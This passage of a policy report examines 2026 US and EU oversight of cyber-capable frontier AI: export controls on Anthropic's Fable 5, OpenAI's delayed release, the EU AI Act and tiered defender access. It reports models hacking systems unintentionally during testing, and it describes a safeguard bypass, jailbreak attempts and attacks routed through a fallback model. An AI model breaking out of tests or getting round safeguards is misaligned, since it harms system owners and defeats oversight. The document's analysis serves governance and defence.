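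The proposed remedy would bring in research centres that the government funds and outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their staff would check the assessments, and the agencies would still make the final decision. This would probably catch technical errors, such as a test that a model passed by cheating. It would be less useful against political pressure, because the Defense Department pays for these centres. Under the same proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, which would address the fear of favouritism more directly.

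Critics disagree about what should replace the current arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to be in charge and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would make that change. Publishing the framework would help address Thierer's complaint about arbitrary rules but would not satisfy Trahan, because the NSA would still decide which models are covered.

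### The testing centre falls silent

The public has also lost a source of information it had before the order. CAISI and its British counterpart published a technical report on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments. By August, members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

It is less certain that anyone told the centre to stop publishing. De Mooy writes that, within days of the June order, the administration "reportedly" told it to do so. The Associated Press confirms that publication stopped but does not mention an instruction, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The timing fits an instruction, but the centre also lost staff and had several changes of leadership in 2026, which could have slowed its reports without a ban.

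The reason matters less to a hospital or a foreign government that relied on the reports. Both the framework and the assessments are secret, so these institutions have to rely on what developers choose to publish, leaks to journalists and tests by outside groups.

### What the September order and accord added

On 29 September, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of federal agencies (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so it was due by 28 November.

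The change of name has had little practical effect on early access. According to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, so renaming the technology would not change which models the order covers.

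The accord that Trump signed with six companies on the same day has more substance. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
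- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord fills some gaps in the June order. It covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and it applies during training, when a model may already be able to break out of a test. The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed cases in which their models did so during testing.

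But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. By 8 November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises, according to ABC News. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so the public might not find out about a bad one. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting on the framework, was not among the six signatories. The companies promised to keep meeting to develop common standards, and according to the accord, some of its measures might eventually become law.

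### Who runs the testing centre now?

CAISI has been renamed CAISSI and, more importantly, there has been a change in who directs its work. It still evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The centre has had no permanent head for months. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology now also serves as acting director.

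In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

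Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Both could be right. Kratsios and Cairncross are also among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about covered models, so a warning from the testers could reach that discussion quickly. But the centre no longer publishes reports that would let anyone else see the warning if the two men ignored it.

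## Can a government delay or stop a release?

The US government did both in June 2026. It forced Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, offline three days after launch, and later that month got OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, while the White House simply asked OpenAI.

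### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm represented a customer suing the government over the order, so it is not a neutral source.

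US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, and lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from other users. A developer that checks its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, so export controls are an unreliable way to stop a release inside the United States.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

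The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

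The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the technical question. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

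Sacks may still have a point about the refusal. Officials had just heard that someone had got past the safeguards on one of the strongest hacking models in the world, and they couldn't be sure the next bypass would be as harmless. Asking for a pause of a few days would have been reasonable, but a worldwide order with no end date is harder to justify.

Anthropic says that US officials and UK AISI also spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. If so, passing the review did not protect Anthropic three days later.

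In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the office that assesses such risks. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published nothing on the matter, so outsiders can't tell what it had advised by 12 June.

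### The terms of the settlement

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, so Fable 5 remained unavailable for a few days while selected users had access to the less protected Mythos 5.

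On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had made three commitments, which Spencer Fane lists from his letter:

- It will look for security risks and deal with them.
- It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models.
- It will tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, its customers got a less useful product and little extra safety.

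Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to agree to later requests, even ones the settlement may not cover.

### How voluntary was OpenAI's preview?

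Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had received no order and faced no stated penalty. In its announcement, it said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The memo is probably closer to the truth, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the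 government's control to its own staff.

Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", and OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. In the following weeks, Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after OpenAI said the government had given it a green light.

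The delay lasted only 13 days. But when OpenAI agreed to it, Anthropic's public model was still offline, reportedly because Anthropic had refused a similar request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had good reason to think that refusing would cost it more than two weeks of sales.

Kessler later made the threat almost explicit when a member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path set out in the June executive order.

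### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. It says the president now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and no single step created a licence, but a developer that has seen the Fable order will treat a request as a requirement.

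The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to a secret power with no clear limits, particularly under an administration that was already in a legal fight with the company. In February, the Pentagon had moved to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. These events don't show that Lutnick acted out of revenge, but that is hard to exclude when the rules are secret.

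The administration denies that it licenses models. But two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A Commerce Department spokesman pointed to how quickly the government had resolved its concerns.

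Lutnick's own words undermine the denial. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to these two companies in June and July, but there was no settled licensing system. A licensing law would specify which products need approval, what the applicant has to show and how long the decision may take. Developers had no such rules, so a company that wanted to comply had to negotiate, and one with good contacts in Washington might well have got better terms than one without.

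### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters about shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of Lutnick's order was unprecedented.

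Export licensing is hard to apply to Fable 5 because almost nobody who uses it receives a copy of the model. If an engineer in Lyon asks it to check some code, only the question and the answer cross the border. To require a licence, the department has to treat the model as controlled technology and the engineer's access to it as an export.

However, the department's earlier advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers would have little need for this bill if the department already had that power.

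The government's best answer is that access allows distillation, which may eventually give a foreign laboratory much of what the weights contain. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. People can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export of the source code.

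Rozenshtein also considers the theory that individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer with a working exploit might qualify, but help with a spreadsheet would not. The theory would support controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

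A further problem is that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited deals with goods that might reach military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Fear of such users is reasonable when a model can write exploits, but the order also covered users such as a Canadian accountant or a Japanese hospital. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

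The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that they said this law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

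### Courts and free speech

A court could settle these questions, but none has. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). An order that lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before a judge has read the arguments.

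A longer case would also be hard to win. The 2018 export control law shields the department from the usual kind of lawsuit, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably and followed proper procedure. A company can still argue that the department went beyond the powers Congress gave it. FedEx tried this in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020) and lost in the district court and on appeal. But FedEx challenged how the department enforced familiar rules on shipments. Anthropic or a customer could make the stronger argument that the law doesn't cover the activity at all.

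Free speech is a separate ground for a challenge. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict information, and the export rules partly reflect this by exempting software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic. Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected under a different law, which governs economic sanctions.

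The First Amendment argument is stronger for some of a model's answers than for others. An essay on medieval trade looks much more like protected speech than a program that breaks into a bank's computers. A court might therefore let the government restrict exploits but not block the model's other answers. No court has yet decided how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers in a case like this one.

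### The effect on allied countries

The order made no exception for allies and treated British, Japanese and Russian users alike, even though British government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the two models weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

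The first stage of the settlement did little to help them, because only US institutions got Mythos 5 back. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. The US government may have had a more specific worry about some of these partners. Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

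European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the incident was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and that the controls may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response. Americans lost access too, which supports him on intent. But a hospital in Lyon that relies on a model to check its software is just as exposed even if the interruption was clumsy rather than hostile.

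Such customers now have a reason to keep a second supplier. Spencer Fane advises companies to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model through government action, and to require vendors to show they can switch to another model. If the second supplier is outside the United States, later American controls will provide less protection. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

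### What the European Union can require

The European Union's AI Act, which has no equivalent in United States law, requires developers to report on their strongest models and allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to restrict a model after launch. It does not require approval before launch.

The duties begin during training. Once a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or the developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Act presumes that such a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

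A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sets out the details. Signatories must specifically assess the risk of cyber attacks, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time they put it on the European market. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. Signatories must also send a first report on a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach.

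The developer of Osprey, the invented model from the previous section, would have told the Commission during training that a large model was coming. But if Osprey launched in Europe on 1 June, its risk report could arrive that same day. Officials who found a problem in the report could act only after customers had started using the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model, carry out its own evaluation, and ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Act sets no fixed limit on how long a restriction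 may last.

The Commission's power over a model that is not yet on the market is less clear. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed break-ins by AI agents during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

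There are good arguments against the lawyers' view. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that breaks into a real company's computers arguably counts as such testing, even if nobody intended it. The Act also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at launch. But these duties apply to developers who supply models in Europe, so the lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that a company keeps entirely to itself in America. If the lawyers are right, a company that withholds a model from Europe also avoids European regulation of that model.

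### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a report on the risks of a new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

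Neither law lets officials block a release, though they can fine a developer that hides an incident or misses a deadline. The duty to report on internal models also gives California information that the public would otherwise rarely get about a withheld model.

### Who should be able to block a model?

Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block AI models shortly before the government used such a power against it. On 10 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that speeds up the other three (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the outside assessment showed "unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against political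 favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that set a stricter standard, under which the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of this provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

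Safety advocates considered the draft too weak, partly because outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. A more basic objection is that the court test would be hard to meet before release, when the model has harmed nobody and the developer holds most of the evidence about what it can do. The government might be able to show that the model writes exploits for hospital software, but not that anyone is about to use them. A judge could then conclude that the danger was serious but not imminent, and the developer could launch.

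In November, Amodei proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The government would be able to block risky training as well as releases, evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and developers would have to carry out risk assessments. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

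Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that suit it better than its rivals. Anthropic could pay for permanent evaluators and withstand a three-month wait more easily than a start-up. But the delay would mostly affect the largest developers, since a much smaller company is unlikely to have a model that triggers it.

Critics who favour light regulation object to the blocking power itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like any other software, will have flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government will now be able to shut down a laboratory each time someone reports one. These critics and the safety advocates both dislike what happened in June, but the critics want officials to have less power over releases, while the advocates want that power to rest on tests and law.

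The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions. The government would have to disclose each one, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The think tank calls two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of these issues. It also wants the safeguards to cover restrictions on open-weight models.

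In the Fable case, the public evidence suggests that the government could not have met the standard in Anthropic's leaked draft. The bypass was narrow and exposed flaws that other models could also find, so it was not an imminent catastrophe. Amodei's June proposal would have required an outside assessment first, and CAISI's reported view of the safeguards would have made a block hard to justify. A law that allowed short emergency restrictions would have let officials pause Fable 5 for a few days while testers checked Amazon's report. Officials would then have had to produce evidence or let the model return.

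## Who may use a restricted model, and what must change before general release?

Vetted defenders can do things with the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI that the public can't, in most cases because their version blocks fewer requests, not because it is more skilled. Before a general release, the developer therefore mainly has to build safeguards that keep everyone else from using the model's hacking skills, while keeping it useful for ordinary programming. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay because it judged its safeguards were not good enough for its next models.

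### How a developer can favour defenders

Security researchers use the term "differential access" for shaping who can use a model's hacking skills, and how, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Blocking these skills for everyone may leave defenders worse off, because attackers can still use an open-weight model, steal a model or build their own, while law-abiding defenders go without.

Researchers distinguish three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

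- **Promote Access** suits models that pose little risk. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to use it, for example by subsidising them.
- **Manage Access** sorts users into tiers. The developer vets them and removes more safeguards for those it trusts more.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few defenders get access, after close vetting and under constant monitoring.

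A developer can judge how dangerous a model is using UK AISI's scale of hacking skill, which runs from 0 (none) to 6 (a state with ample resources). The developer should rate the model by its best skill. If it scores 2 at avoiding detection but 5 at writing exploits, the developer should treat it as a 5, because an attacker could use the exploits and avoid detection in some other way.

The developer then has to choose which defenders get access. It needs to know how much harm a break-in at each organisation would cause, and whether the organisation can use the model well and keep intruders out of its account. The maker of a major operating system usually qualifies on both counts. A water utility matters just as much to its customers, but may have no staff to run the model. An independent researcher may have no important systems to protect but still find flaws in software that millions of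 people use.

Suppose 300 hospitals use the X-ray program from the earlier example. If the developer gave each hospital access to the model, it would have 300 accounts to vet and protect, and the hospitals couldn't correct the program's code anyway. The small company that maintains the program needs only one account, and its patch can protect every hospital that installs it. But if the company's security is poor, an attacker could steal its login and use the model.

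The developer can avoid that danger through indirect access, in which it runs the model itself and gives the defender only the results. For example, it could scan the X-ray program and send the company a report with a proposed patch. In the strictest version, a single operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model and stage realistic attacks on hospitals and utilities that asked for them. No one could steal access from the defender, because it would have none. But the defender would have to reveal its own weaknesses to the operator, and the operator would have to do nearly all the work.

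### Project Glasswing's partners and terms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, with access limited to about 50 organisations. Besides software makers, the launch partners included the bank JPMorganChase, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their most important systems. It expected them to search their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage break-ins to check their defences. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. After the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

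The June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

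Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This selection favours suppliers whose software many others rely on, in line with differential access theory. But an attack on a regional hospital could never affect that many people, so the hospital depended on its suppliers being members.

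### How Glasswing's findings reach software makers

Partners can fix flaws in their own code. Open-source software is harder to fix because volunteers often maintain it, so Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces each flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and then write a detailed report to the maintainers. Some maintainers prefer to get the model's findings unchecked, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by late May.

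Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. If the model found a flaw on 1 May and the maintainers released a patch on 20 May, Anthropic would publish the details around 4 July. Without a patch, it would publish them on 30 July.

In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In the open-source projects, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. This sample is much larger than the 198 reviews Anthropic cited in April, and it makes the model's severity ratings look considerably less accurate.

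Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found "something fishy" about the data and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic had a plausible explanation for the low number: most of the 90-day periods were still running, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and a few overworked maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. It also had good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but Schneier was right that outsiders couldn't check the totals.

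Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, reports that this total comes from only 33 partners and that fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched.

### Letting the developer do the work

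Anthropic has added several kinds of indirect access since the summer. Claude Security, which scans business customers' code, began using Mythos 5 in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Customers see what the model finds but cannot give it other tasks. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in free usage for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

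On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. It also started a programme that sends its engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. These offers reach defenders who lack the staff to run a restricted model themselves.

An attacker who never uses the model can still benefit from a list of the flaws it finds. For example, a customer could upload a copy of a widely used open-source program, claim to be checking its suppliers, and receive flaws that nobody else knew about. The developer therefore needs to know who owns the code, or at least to report any serious flaw to the maintainers when it tells the customer.

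### Access tiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic moved towards Manage Access on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams access to less capable models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and the higher tiers block less. In May, OpenAI described the levels of its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

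| Level | Who can use it | Checks | What the safeguards block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models (October) | Anyone | Ordinary account | Most cyber work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Application, with an answer intended within days | Most attack work, including break-in tests |
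| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised break-in tests | Review lasting a few weeks | Physical harm and mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Glasswing members and organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government | Least of all the tiers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (May) | Anyone | Ordinary account | Writing exploits, even for published flaws |
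| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Check of identity and purpose | Stealing passwords, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and account controls | Least of the three levels |

OpenAI illustrated its levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, the model built a vulnerable practice server and an exploit for it, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

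Even if an identity check confirms who a tester is, OpenAI may not know whether the live website's owner agreed to the test. The company wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission.

Applicants must tell OpenAI about their organisation, its security work and how they plan to use the model. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have also needed a phishing-resistant login, which makes it harder to steal a trusted account. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber has limits when customers reach it through other companies' platforms, because OpenAI can see less of who is using it and why. OpenAI kept this division between public and restricted abilities for GPT-6 Astra in September.

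Anthropic requires organisations in its tiers to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, though it planned an option for autumn that would avoid this. Monitoring matters most above Defense Access. In Anthropic's own test with CyScenarioBench, the attack scenarios described earlier, the safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time and stopped the model under Defense Access in 46 of 50 runs. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of the 50 runs, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, vetting and monitoring provide nearly all the protection against an ordinary attack on a company.

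Google also made a restricted release on 30 September. It withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By then, all three leading American developers had restricted who could use a frontier model or some of its abilities.

These programmes also give the developers influence over the security industry. Companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they now also need access to the best models. A small security firm that waits weeks for approval may lose a contract to a rival that already has access. Published tiers are fairer than invitations because a firm can see which tier it might qualify for. However, Anthropic still decides who gets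 access, and the US government has a part in the decision for the highest tier.

### The safeguards on a public model

Developers combine refusal training, misuse classifiers and account monitoring because each sometimes fails. Monitoring can reveal patterns that a single request would not, such as a user asking for ten harmless-looking pieces of an attack in ten conversations. To make this possible, Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it doesn't train new models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

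A classifier has to draw a line somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. On Fable 5, Anthropic blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, and adds what it calls a safety margin by also blocking many that are probably harmless. This margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Somebody who gets slightly past the classifier therefore usually reaches only the probably harmless material. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June was of this kind.

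The most serious kind of bypass is a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one for rewards and found none. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. A well-funded attacker would have far more time than the institute did, so the outside researchers' failure to find one should be less reassuring.

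Anthropic says Fable 5 scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because it passes blocked requests to that model. This fallback is less annoying for honest users than a flat refusal, but it also gives attackers another model to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model. Those attackers got past the safeguards but did not get the stronger model's skills.

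### Missed attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day and 100 of them are attacks. A classifier that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sessions will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 honest sessions. If the developer relaxed it to flag only 0.4 percent of honest sessions, it would stop about 6,000 fewer of them a day, but it might then catch only 95 percent of attacks, so five would get through instead of one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one attack can do, so a developer can justify more false alarms for a stronger model.

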